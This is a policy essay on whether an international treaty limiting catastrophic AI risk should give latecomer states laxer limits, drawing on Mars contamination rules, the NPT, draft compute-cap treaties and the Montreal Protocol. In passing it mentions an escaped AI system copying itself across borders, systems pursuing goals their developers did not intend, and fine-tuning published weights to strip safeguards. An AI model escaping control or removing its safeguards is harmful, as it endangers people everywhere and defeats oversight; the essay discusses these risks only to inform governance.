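Mars is an imperfect precedent for AI. Nobody lived there, and the shares of risk went to countries that already had rockets, not to countries that might want rockets later. The scheme also faced a weakest-link objection. *Planetary Contamination II*, an article on Soviet and American practice, warned that stricter rules could greatly increase the cost of a nation's space programme without significantly reducing the chance of contamination, because too much depended on what the Soviet Union had already sent to Mars and would send in the next decade. The article compared the problem to fallout from nuclear tests, where each nation's policy had to take account of what the others did.

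### Why the budget is hard to use

In 1984, COSPAR stopped basing its policy on its numerical budget. The calculation depended on the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars, and published estimates of that chance varied by up to ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. The National Research Council committee that recommended a figure in 1978 did so "reluctantly". COSPAR replaced the budget with categories based on a mission's destination and purpose. A lander that searches for life has to be cleaner than one that only studies rocks, whoever launches it.

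Estimates for AI also vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as putting it at 10 to 25 per cent. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about how AI will eventually turn out, and an inspector can't use them to determine whether a particular laboratory's annual risk is 0.05 or 0.3 per cent.

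In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered a shorter period, from 2025 to 2030. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more if companies and governments carried on as usual. That is about 2.1 per cent a year for each of the 18, four times the whole budget in the example. Even with cost-effective safeguards, they put the chance above 5 per cent for all 24. Their definition of catastrophe was broad, including financial losses of more than $100 billion, and according to the study, some biases may have inflated their answers. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the leaders have already exceeded the budget, and a latecomer could get a share only after very large cuts in risk elsewhere.

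A uniform ceiling depends less on precise risk estimates than a budget divided between states. States can ban any model that guides a novice through making a biological weapon without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, but they would have to quantify both shares to give one state six times as much as another. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A budget would make that temptation stronger, because each company's low estimate would leave more room for other developers, who would then have less reason to challenge it.

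The formula also assumes that the developers' failures are independent. Harrison and North criticised the Mars calculations for the same assumption. They imagined a tack that has an even chance of landing heads on a single toss. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000 if the tosses are independent, but one half if the tack always lands the same way and we don't know which. Similarly, if contamination depended only on whether Mars could support life from Earth, a thousand microbes would be no more dangerous than one.

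Most AI developers also train their systems in similar ways, and nobody knows whether those methods will keep much more capable systems under control. In the extreme case, a safer developer would fail only in circumstances where every riskier one failed too. The total risk would then equal the largest single risk, so the laxest limit would set the risk for the whole world. Five developers at 0.1 per cent each would create a total risk of 0.1 per cent. Four at 0.05 per cent each and a latecomer at 0.3 per cent would create a total of 0.3 per cent, three times as much, although the shares add up to 0.5 per cent in both cases. The truth is probably somewhere between the two extremes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists how to account for risk that accumulates across developers as an unsolved question.

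New entrants would soon exhaust the budget as well. Two latecomers at 0.3 per cent each would break the 0.5 per cent cap even if all four leaders shut down. Shares based on population would avoid this but would be of limited use to some poor countries. India would get about 0.09 per cent a year and the United States 0.02 per cent for all its developers together. Malawi would get about 0.0013 per cent, or 1 in 75,000, a far stricter limit than any the leaders meet in the example. Malawi might sell its share, but it could hardly run a frontier laboratory within that limit.

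The latecomer's larger share is safe only if the leaders have made their cuts. If the four leaders stay at 0.1 per cent while the latecomer starts at 0.3 per cent, the total is 0.70 per cent. Competition makes it likely that the leaders will not cut. Gan models three companies racing through a period in which AI does more and more of AI research. In his main scenario, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a common rule on the pace of research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 per cent. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals only partly slow down and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Adding companies raises the total risk in the cases he calculates. The figures are illustrative, and the 75 per cent comes from another group's scenario, but the reasoning is a good argument for making the leaders cut first.

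Gan's model also raises doubt about whether latecomers need the extra allowance. In his main scenario, each year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. A developer that reached today's frontier two years from now, with access to others' findings, could face only about an eighth of the hazard for the same capability. It is unknown whether safety research works this well, but if it reduces the hazard at all, sharing the results would help a latecomer without using up any of the budget.

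In principle, therefore, unequal limits need not make the world more dangerous. But to rely on this in a treaty, states would need to measure small probabilities of catastrophe, understand how they are correlated, and enforce cuts on the most powerful developers. At present they can't do any of these well.

### States without a frontier developer

Much of this may seem irrelevant to Malawi. A state with no frontier developer adds zero to the formula, and a permission has no effect if nobody uses it. The leading developers with the worst safety records are in other countries. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. If the world's safety depends on its weakest link, that link is probably in a state with plenty of money or engineers.

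But a laxer limit in one state can also attract developers from elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "regulatory flight" for companies moving their work to places with less burdensome rules, and the international seabed tribunal has given a similar warning about mining companies and lax sponsoring states. The incentive to move grows as the rules elsewhere become stricter, so a single lax state would attract few developers today, when hardly any government forbids them anything, but many more under a treaty that banned dangerous models everywhere else.

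A company can take up the offer without moving its staff, since engineers in San Francisco can train a model on rented computers in another country. Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that decisions in countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could matter to the whole world for this reason. India had by then built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. The Gulf states have since planned much larger sites, including a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 announced in May 2025 for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

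The Emirates couldn't authorise a dangerous training run at such a site on their own, because OpenAI would still be an American company using chips that need American export licences, and the US government could forbid the run. A developer in Abu Dhabi with local owners and Chinese chips would be harder to stop. Either kind of project is unlikely in a poor state without reliable electricity, so developers are most likely to relocate to richer states that might claim developing status.

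Releasing model weights is a more serious problem for differentiated limits, because a permissive state needs no data centre for it. Once someone there lawfully publishes the weights, people in every other state can download them. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, and remove its safeguards in the process. Abungu and colleagues include fine-tuning among the ways developers in the Global South could become important.

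A state could limit this danger by allowing use but not publication. A Ghanaian research hospital that ran a powerful model on a guarded server would create some risk of theft or misuse, but much less than a public download would. Countries could perhaps set slightly different rules for such uses, but different rules on publishing dangerous weights wouldn't work, because weights published in the most permissive state would be available in all the others.

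The time openly published models take to match the best closed ones also matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open models were about a year behind, and in late 2025 that the average gap was about three months. The two estimates used different measures, so the difference between them may overstate how much the gap shrank. On either estimate, if a state refuses to license a closed model, its citizens may still be able to download something similar within about a year.

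Reaching a given level of performance is also getting cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation this takes in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. If the trend continues, matching a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train now will take about an eighth of that in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. Many more organisations could afford the four-year figure, which is less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A state without a frontier developer today might therefore have a company that can build today's frontier model before a treaty is ten years old. A laxer limit for that state could matter a great deal by then, even if it looks harmless when governments sign the treaty.

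### Loss of control, biological misuse and cyberattacks

How much a laxer limit endangers other countries depends on the kind of disaster it allows. Loss of control is most likely with the most capable systems, which only a few organisations can build for now. A laxer limit in Malawi would add almost nothing to this danger, while one in China or the United States could add a lot. If a system escaped, it could copy itself to computers in other countries, so no state could count on keeping the harm within its borders.

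Open publication might even reduce this risk. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow down as much as they would under a common rule. He adds that in practice companies publish late and keep much of their research private. His model also covers only harm from systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, not harm from people who misuse a published AI model.

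Biological misuse fits the weakest-link account best. The model need not be the newest or the largest, and its user could be anywhere. If France banned a model's weights, someone there could still download them from a server in a country that allows them. The attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, which gives governments other chances to intervene. But some controls at that stage have weak links too, because an attacker refused by careful DNA synthesis companies can order from one that doesn't check its customers.

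How far the damage spreads depends on the germ. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so an attack with it would mostly kill people near the place of release. A contagious virus could reach every country. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic study of COVID-19, likewise makes the point that a country that relaxes its public health controls and lets an outbreak begin puts all the others at risk. If one state sets a higher limit for models that could help someone start a pandemic, it exposes every other state to the added risk.

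Cyberattacks cross borders even faster, but the harm is easier to contain. The attacker, the model and the victim can be in three different countries. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. Neither was a catastrophe. Governments can reduce the damage by repairing software, keeping backups and disconnecting vital systems from the internet. Defenders can also use the same AI models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

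States can therefore protect themselves better against a neighbour's lax rules on cyberattacks than against its lax rules on viruses. This makes cyber risk the easiest of the three to divide, but the division does not favour poorer states. If Kenya licensed a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers, a bank in Zurich could probably afford to defend itself, but a hospital in Lilongwe with ten-year-old software and no security staff probably could not.

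## Whether a uniform ceiling preserves the leaders' advantage

A uniform ceiling is the simplest remedy if one state's laxer limit endangers everyone, but it can affect states very differently when some are far ahead. American and Chinese companies built the most capable AI systems without any international limit, and their governments would have the most influence over a treaty. If the treaty stopped every developer at the same point, latecomers could reasonably suspect that safety was an excuse for keeping them behind.

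### Free trade and nuclear weapons

In the nineteenth century, Britain urged free trade on Germany and the United States after growing rich behind its own tariffs. The German economist Friedrich List accused the British of trying to "kick away the ladder" they had climbed. The Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang made the same accusation against modern development advice in his book *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). In *The real lesson for developing countries*, Chang argues that rich countries did not develop through the free trade and strong patent law they now press on poorer ones. According to his book, they used high tariffs and stole industrial technologies from one another. In a journal article also called *Kicking Away the Ladder*, he proposes changing the global rules so that developing countries can make more use of tariffs and subsidies to protect new industries.

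The leaders in AI were free to train ever larger models and sell them without asking permission, and they used that freedom to gain customers, experienced staff and money for more chips. A latecomer denied the same freedom could say that the leaders discovered the danger only once they were ahead.

The comparison has limits. A tariff that protects Korean carmakers costs foreign carmakers some sales, whereas a dangerous AI model could kill people abroad. Hypocrisy doesn't make a rule wrong either, since a country that used asbestos for a century can still be right to warn others against it. But Chang complains of more than hypocrisy, arguing that the recommended policies led to a collapse in developing countries' growth. The equivalent test for an AI ceiling is whether it would hold latecomers back.

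The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a closer comparison because it concerns a danger to everyone. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to negotiate disarmament, and every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. China's first test, in October 1964, was early enough for it to qualify, but India's, in 1974, was too late.

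India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Telegraph India's *Unequal pact*, an editorial on the treaty's 2026 review conference, calls it "a document rooted in discrimination" because five states keep their nuclear weapons while all others must do without. The editorial adds that the five have not met their own commitments under it. China is expanding its arsenal, and Russia has lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons.

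India's objection to the NPT is an argument against unequal limits, though it is often cited as an argument against global limits in general. The NPT is a differentiated limit that favours the strongest states. A ceiling that bound American and Chinese developers as tightly as Indian ones would largely meet the objection. But a ceiling that let the leaders keep what they had already built would repeat the NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967, with the new cut-off being the day the AI treaty entered into force.

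The NPT probably limited the number of nuclear states, and 191 states have joined it. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has lived with these exceptions so far, but it might not survive a single exception to a ban on uncontrollable AI. Leaders therefore have a practical reason to care whether latecomers find such a ban fair.

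### Recent charges against AI governance

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that states and companies with the most resources "cement their dominance over governance structures" as well as their technical lead. Poorer countries then have to adopt systems and standards made for other places, which Okolo and Raji call a form of technological colonialism. They report that China and the United States together hold about 84 per cent of AI patents. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African policy, also warns of "governance dependency", in which rules written elsewhere shape African systems without reflecting African priorities.

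The membership of the main network of government AI safety institutes supports part of this complaint. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), only two of its eleven members, Kenya and Singapore, are from the Global South. The paper also objects that the institutes study frontier models and leave out the harm that ordinary AI systems already do in poorer countries. ABP Live's *India's AI Moment* is milder, saying that concern about catastrophic risks deserves attention but often reflects the priorities of advanced economies.

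Indian commentators worry particularly about a deal between the two leaders, the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Hindustan Times' *Why the Sino-USA AI dialogue should matter to India* suggests that the two countries could use the dialogue to share resources, and predicts that their dominance will create a "stratified digital order" with most of the Global South near the bottom. In *Ahimsa against extinction*, Kumar (2026) wants AI governance to address both the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and its concentration in two countries.

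These writers object mainly to who makes the rules and who owns the technology. None of them argues in detail that a ceiling on catastrophic risk would keep the current leaders ahead. The Pakistani foreign minister's remark that a slowdown could become "gatekeeping" comes closer, but he didn't describe the kind of slowdown he feared. The writers' evidence supports giving latecomers more say. Whether a ceiling would also hold latecomers back depends on the treaty's wording.

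### Four kinds of ceiling

| Kind of ceiling | Whom it restricts most at first | Likely effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on capability | Developers at or near the cap | Followers catch up, unless leaders keep models above it |
| A halt on new training | Every developer at once | The present order stays in place |
| Costly safeguards | Entrants with small budgets | The gap widens |
| Control of chips and model access | States that have to import both | Owners gain power over everyone else |

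A cap on capability restricts leaders first because they reach it first. If a treaty banned models that could carry out a large cyberattack on their own, the most advanced laboratories would have to stop or change course, while a weaker one in Bangalore could keep improving its models for years. The leaders might not stay ahead for long. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Countries without frontier developers would take longer to catch up, but the level they had to reach would no longer rise each year.

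A halt on new training preserves the leaders' advantage. The developer with the best model on the day of the halt keeps the best model, and a company that planned to overtake it next year can't try. Rivals could still compete on price or by building better products around existing models, and anyone could keep using models with published weights. But a country without a good model of its own would have to rely on models that others chose to sell or publish.

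Costly safeguards can harm entrants even when every developer follows the same rule. Suppose that outside evaluation and protection against theft cost $50 million per model, whatever its size. That would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, the level Okolo and Raji expect the largest runs to reach by 2027, but would make a $10 million run six times as expensive. Regulators can avoid much of this by exempting models too weak to be dangerous, much as the EU reserves its strictest duties for models above a compute threshold. Entrants would still face the cost as they approached the frontier, when they would most need money for chips.

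Restricting chips and model access favours whoever already has them. Africa has fewer AI training processors than other regions, while Meta alone reportedly uses more than 250,000, according to The Telegraph India's *AI and multilateralism*. A treaty that restricted chip sales to reduce the number of dangerous projects would leave Meta with the chips it already has. Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* (2026) describes AI governance as "a contest over access", and limits on chips and model access fit that description better than other kinds of ceiling do.

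Most real treaties would combine several of these measures. A treaty could pair a cap that helped followers catch up with chip controls that stopped them from doing so. A government that looked only at the cap would misjudge the treaty's overall effect.

### A worked example

Suppose the leading developer has trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, the follower has reached 10²⁵, and a treaty caps all new training at 10²⁶. If the follower's training compute grows fivefold a year, it will reach the cap in log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4 years. Whether the leader then keeps its advantage depends mainly on grandfathering, which means exempting what already exists from a new rule.

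| Rule | Leader after 1.4 years | Follower after 1.4 years | Gap in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, and the leader also grows fivefold a year | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | A hundredfold |
| Cap of 10²⁶, and the leader keeps its old model | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | Tenfold |
| Cap of 10²⁶, and the leader withdraws its old model | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | None |

Even with grandfathering, the cap shrinks the gap from a hundredfold to tenfold, and the leader could cite this as proof that the treaty helps latecomers. The follower could correctly reply that without a cap, it would have matched the leader by training a 10²⁷ model in about 2.9 years, and that under the treaty it may never do so.

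Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so they could close the remaining gap if the treaty allowed them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a new 10²⁶ model would match the leader's old one after about 2.1 years, if the follower had access to the new methods.

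However, this is a poor solution for a safety treaty. If the drafters banned new 10²⁷ models because of what those models could do, they would have to lower the cap as methods improved, to about 10²⁵ after 2.1 years. The follower would then stay behind the exempted model for as long as the treaty worked as intended.

A supporter of grandfathering could reply that the exempted models are safe enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar cap and would let people keep running existing systems because "these systems are not catastrophically dangerous". On this view, the cap guards against what a 10²⁷ run would produce with next year's methods. That is a sensible reason for a margin of safety, but a follower could reasonably ask why, if the leader's model is safe enough to sell, nobody else may build one that is equally capable and no more dangerous.

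A treaty could let followers match the best exempted model by setting the limit at that model's capability. But nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so drafters limit compute instead. The followers' disadvantage results partly from using compute as a proxy for capability.

Withdrawal is fairer to latecomers but harder to enforce. Before shutting down a large model, a leader could use its answers to train a smaller one that falls within the cap. This technique, called distillation, would preserve some of the leader's advantage. No government can withdraw a model whose weights are already public, though latecomers have that model too.

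Leading states have occasionally given up weapons they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. It also fixed the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower figure. The leaders' willingness to scrap ships didn't persuade the Japanese navy to accept a permanent third place, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

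### Two draft treaties

Two published drafts share the same basic cap on training but would treat latecomers very differently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. It has no exception for older models, so a company with a 10²⁷ model would have to shut it down. The follower in the worked example would also lose its 10²⁵ model, and everyone would restart below the same limit.

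This is the stricter and more equal draft. The charge that leaders would keep their gains hardly applies to it, at least for models, but leaders would still have their chips, their money and staff who knew how to build larger systems if states ever lifted the ban.

Miotti's draft would also burden entrants by requiring anyone who develops or uses a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and assessments of the probability of harm. The lower threshold is a millionth of the leader's 10²⁷, so a university in Accra might need an audit for a model far below the frontier. In return, states promise only to work in good faith towards sharing the benefits of safe AI.

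The second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The draft bans every member from starting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and limits further training of models that predate the treaty to 10²³ operations. Developers could therefore make only limited changes to old models, but no article requires anyone to stop running them.

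This is grandfathering, because the leader would keep its 10²⁷ model while a country starting from nothing could build only up to 10²⁴, a thousandfold gap in training compute. *An International Agreement*, a fuller version of the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap in mid-2025. The practical reason it gives for leaving them alone is that the weights of many are public, so nobody could prevent their use. That reason does not apply to a closed model on a company's own servers, which inspectors could check.

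Both versions also restrict research into better training methods, better chips and ways of training on ordinary computers. These restrictions serve a safety purpose, because without them developers could build increasingly capable systems under a fixed cap. They would also keep followers from matching the exempted models with less compute. Together, grandfathering and the research restrictions do more than any other provisions to preserve the lead.

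Below the cap, the second draft is fairly open to newcomers. MIRI estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a 10²² run in around a week. By the same arithmetic, 160 chips costing about $5 million could complete a run at the 10²⁴ cap in ten weeks. Many middle-income countries could afford that. A laboratory in Nairobi might train a new model as large as any new one in California, though Californian laboratories could still sell their old models.

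### Who governs, and who stays outside

The two versions of the second draft set the same cap but give latecomers very different shares in decisions. In the original, each member has one vote in a conference that sets overall policy. A fifteen-seat council can revise the thresholds by majority. Five of the seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference elects the other ten, taking geographic balance into account. Poorer states could win many of those ten.

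In the MIRI version, the council initially has two members, the United States and China, and each can veto any decision. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, so the Nairobi laboratory would need permission from both of its strongest competitors. MIRI defends this arrangement by arguing that no agreement could work without those two countries and that a smaller council can respond faster. In return, council members pay the regular budget. But the arrangement would also let Washington and Beijing use safety as a pretext for protecting their lead, if they wanted to.

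Neither version gives latecomers access to the leaders' best models. Under the original draft, members need the owner's permission to use models they didn't train. Members can normally buy chips from one another under supervision, but the draft has no similar presumption in favor of sales of chip-making equipment, so a country that doesn't yet make advanced chips would find it hard to start.

States outside the treaty would fare much worse. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment. If an outsider appeared to be building superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member may leave after twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A poor state that refused to join would therefore have to give up advanced AI hardware altogether.

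These provisions follow from the belief that one uncontrolled AI system anywhere could kill everyone. On that view, a state's poverty would not reduce the danger, so it makes sense to treat rich and poor states outside the agreement alike. Because the consequences of refusing the terms are so harsh, it is also more important that poor states have a real part in writing them.

Finke's discussion of withdrawal shows how easily safety and advantage become mixed. He imagines an agreement between China and the NATO states, and an outsider that suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap. He recommends a four-month notice period so that signatories who wanted to leave would have time to "stay ahead". The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about that long. He reasons that the outsider would not be bound by the safety rules. From the outsider's perspective, however, the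 members would restrain themselves only as long as they kept their lead.

Some proposals avoid a permanent national lead by reserving the most powerful systems for a shared institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several, including one that would allow only a joint laboratory to exceed 10²³ operations and another that would allow only a multinational consortium to exceed 10²⁴. Under such an arrangement, the cap would not preserve the leading states' advantage, but only if latecomers belonged to the institution and could use what it built.

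### What each side would give up

A defender of a uniform ceiling can answer that the leaders would lose the most. They have the largest AI companies and the largest projects to cancel, and the IMF expects the United States to gain more from AI than any other country. MIRI lists the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of its agreement. An American senator might therefore attack the agreement for giving up that lead, even though an Indian commentator accused it of preserving American dominance.

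This answer is convincing for a cap that forces leaders to stop while others catch up, but much less so for a halt that leaves existing models on sale. Under such a halt, the leaders would lose future products, but they would also save the billions of dollars that each new generation costs and face no threat from new rivals, so an established company might do quite well. How much the leaders lose depends on the same clauses as the latecomers' complaint.

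The largest loss in dollars need not be the most serious. A delayed model might cost a Californian company a great deal of profit and deprive a clinic in Malawi of a useful diagnostic tool. Latecomers who have to wait for benefits because the leaders created the danger have a reasonable claim to compensation or shared access, even under a fair cap.

The other reply is that a catastrophe would harm latecomers too, and perhaps harm them most. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* expects the worst harm to fall on states with few resources to absorb shocks.

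Unrestricted AI progress could also keep poorer countries from catching up. Many countries became richer by selling cheap manufactured goods abroad, and others hope to do the same with office work such as programming and customer support. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* warns that AI systems able to replace remote workers could do this work for less than people in developing countries charge. A country trying to move from farming to office services could then lose this way of growing richer, even if every AI system behaved safely. A ceiling that slowed the development of such systems might give the country more time, but it would also delay tools that could make its workers more productive.

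These replies give latecomers good reasons to want a ceiling, but they don't show that any particular ceiling is fair. India could be safer with the MIRI agreement than with no agreement and still be right to object to a two-member council. The objection that a ceiling preserves the leaders' advantage is therefore a reason to change the exemptions, research rules and voting rules. A treaty can change these without allowing anyone to have a more dangerous model.

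### Whether a laxer limit would help

A cap on training compute matters only to a developer that has the means to reach it. This limits the value of giving latecomers a higher cap, which is often taken to follow from the charge that a uniform cap preserves the leaders' advantage. Suppose the common cap is 10²⁶ operations and the largest run that anyone in a poorer country can manage is 10²². Even if that country's training compute grows fivefold every year, it will take about 5.7 years to reach the cap. Until then, raising its limit to 10²⁷ would change nothing.

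The obstacles are shortages of chips, power and staff, which a higher legal limit would not fix. A data centre in Lusaka would still be short of electricity, and its engineers could still leave for London. Okolo and Raji point out that skilled researchers tend to move to countries with higher salaries and better equipment.

A laxer limit would also give weak regulators more dangerous systems to supervise. Chowdhury and Das (2026) say in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia are drafting rules without the institutions to make them work.

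India is a harder case because, with a national AI programme worth about 104 billion rupees, it might reach a cap within a few years and be constrained by it. For now, analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think wider use of AI matters more to India than a slowdown at the frontier. Indian companies could achieve a great deal with better access to chips and existing models before they needed permission to build systems more dangerous than American law allowed.

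Chang's own remedy, leaving poorer countries free to protect and subsidise new industries, also counts against a laxer limit. Trade and patent rules might prevent India from doing this for its AI developers, but a common limit on risk would not.

A very low cap weakens this argument, because more countries would reach it soon. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations, a country that can manage 10²² today would reach it in about 2.9 years, and could then complain that the leaders were still selling models trained with a thousand times more compute. Yet to match those models, it would need 100,000 times its current training compute, which would take about 7.2 years at the same rapid pace. By then it would have the chips, power and staff of a leading AI state, and would no longer have the poverty that justified its exemption.

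## How the ozone and seabed regimes treated poorer states

States have already had to choose between a common standard and special treatment for poorer countries in other treaties. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they gave developing states ten extra years. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, an international court found that poorer states owe the same general duty of care as richer ones. The ozone treaty is a closer model for an AI ban than the climate treaties because it forbids states to make something. The seabed opinion deals directly with companies that look for a lenient government.

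### Who could delay under the Montreal Protocol

Ozone high in the atmosphere shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, release chlorine that breaks down this ozone. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country postpone its cuts "to meet its basic domestic needs" if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 5*). Americans were then using more than a kilogram each.

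A qualifying state had to stay below 0.3 kilograms per person a year during the delay. This cap was generous for a populous country. China had about 1.1 billion people in 1990, so it could have used some 330,000 tonnes a year.

When the cuts began, each state measured them from its average consumption in 1995–1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. A state that used more in those years could use more later, which gave governments a reason to let consumption grow until 1997. An AI treaty that measured cuts from a future level of computing power would likewise reward states for building quickly.

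| Step for CFCs | Other states | Article 5 states |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989, at the 1986 level | 1999, at the 1995–1997 average or the per-person cap |
| Cuts | 75 per cent by 1994 | 50 per cent by 2005 and 85 per cent by 2007 |
| End, with small exceptions | 1996 | 2010 |

At a meeting in London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000 and gave poorer states until 2010, ten years longer. Richer states later brought their own deadline forward to 1996, while poorer states kept theirs, so the final deadlines were 14 years apart.

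The parties used the same method in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate. This time they split the developing states into two groups. Most had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it to 20 per cent of their starting level by 2045. A smaller group has until 2028 to freeze and until 2047 to reach 15 per cent. The smaller group includes India, but also several rich Gulf states, which argued that substitutes worked poorly in their heat.

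A state also does not lose Article 5 status by becoming rich. Singapore, South Korea and Qatar still have it. In its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counts 147 Article 5 countries, about three-quarters of the treaty's 198 parties.

### The Multilateral Fund

The delay alone did not persuade the largest developing states to join. In the 1987 version of Article 5, which the Ozone Secretariat also publishes, governments promised only to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes. China and India stayed out until the London meeting, where richer states agreed to a fund that would pay poorer states' extra phase-out costs, and both joined within two years.

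When the Fund's secretariat opened in January 1991, only 21 developing countries had ratified the protocol, according to a booklet by the Multilateral Fund (2014). Every country has now ratified it. Money was one reason, and trade controls were another. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* controls trade with non-parties, so a state that stayed out risked losing its supply of CFCs before it had anything to replace them.

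Recipients also share control of the money. Seven Article 5 states and seven others sit on the Fund's executive committee, according to the *Replenishment Report* (2023) by IGSD, a Washington environmental institute. If the members can't agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group. The parties use a similar double majority to change the phase-out dates, so neither group can outvote the other. In return, recipients have obligations. The Fund pays according to results, has outsiders verify them, and penalises states that miss their targets.

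The Multilateral Fund paid out $3.9 billion between 1991 and 2025, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That is about half of 1 per cent of what the largest American technology companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. A similar fund for testing AI models would be cheap by the industry's standards.

Paying for compliance gives recipients an excuse when the money is late. A developing state that can't meet its targets because finance or technology hasn't arrived may notify the secretariat, and other states can't start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the case. This excuse is narrower than the one in the climate convention, because the other parties decide what to do next, but it could matter soon. The treaty's expert panel estimated that the Fund would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029, according to an Ozone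 Secretariat document. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported.

### Growth, smuggling and the missing CFC-11

By most measures the treaty has worked. The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Article 5 countries as a group are also ahead of schedule in cutting their use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the milder chemicals that first replaced CFCs. They must end almost all HCFC use by 2030, ten years after richer states.

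The delay for poorer states also caused problems. Factories in China and India made more CFCs in the mid-1990s than when governments signed the treaty. After richer states ended most production, smugglers sold CFCs to people with old refrigerators and car air conditioners, and Miami became a major port of entry. The delay only partly explains the smuggling, because much of the early contraband came from Russia, which had no right to a delay but missed its deadline.

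The best-known breach came after 2010, when the same ban applied to all countries. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported it, based on air measurements at remote sites. The concentration of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, fell steadily from 2002 to 2012. The decline then slowed by about half, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

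Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so the slowdown in its decline did not by itself prove new production. Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, which suggested a northern source. At an observatory in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 now also carried industrial chemicals typical of eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, though changes in air circulation meant the true rise might be only half as large. Leaks from old products would have had to increase implausibly fast to explain the rise, so they concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 in secret.

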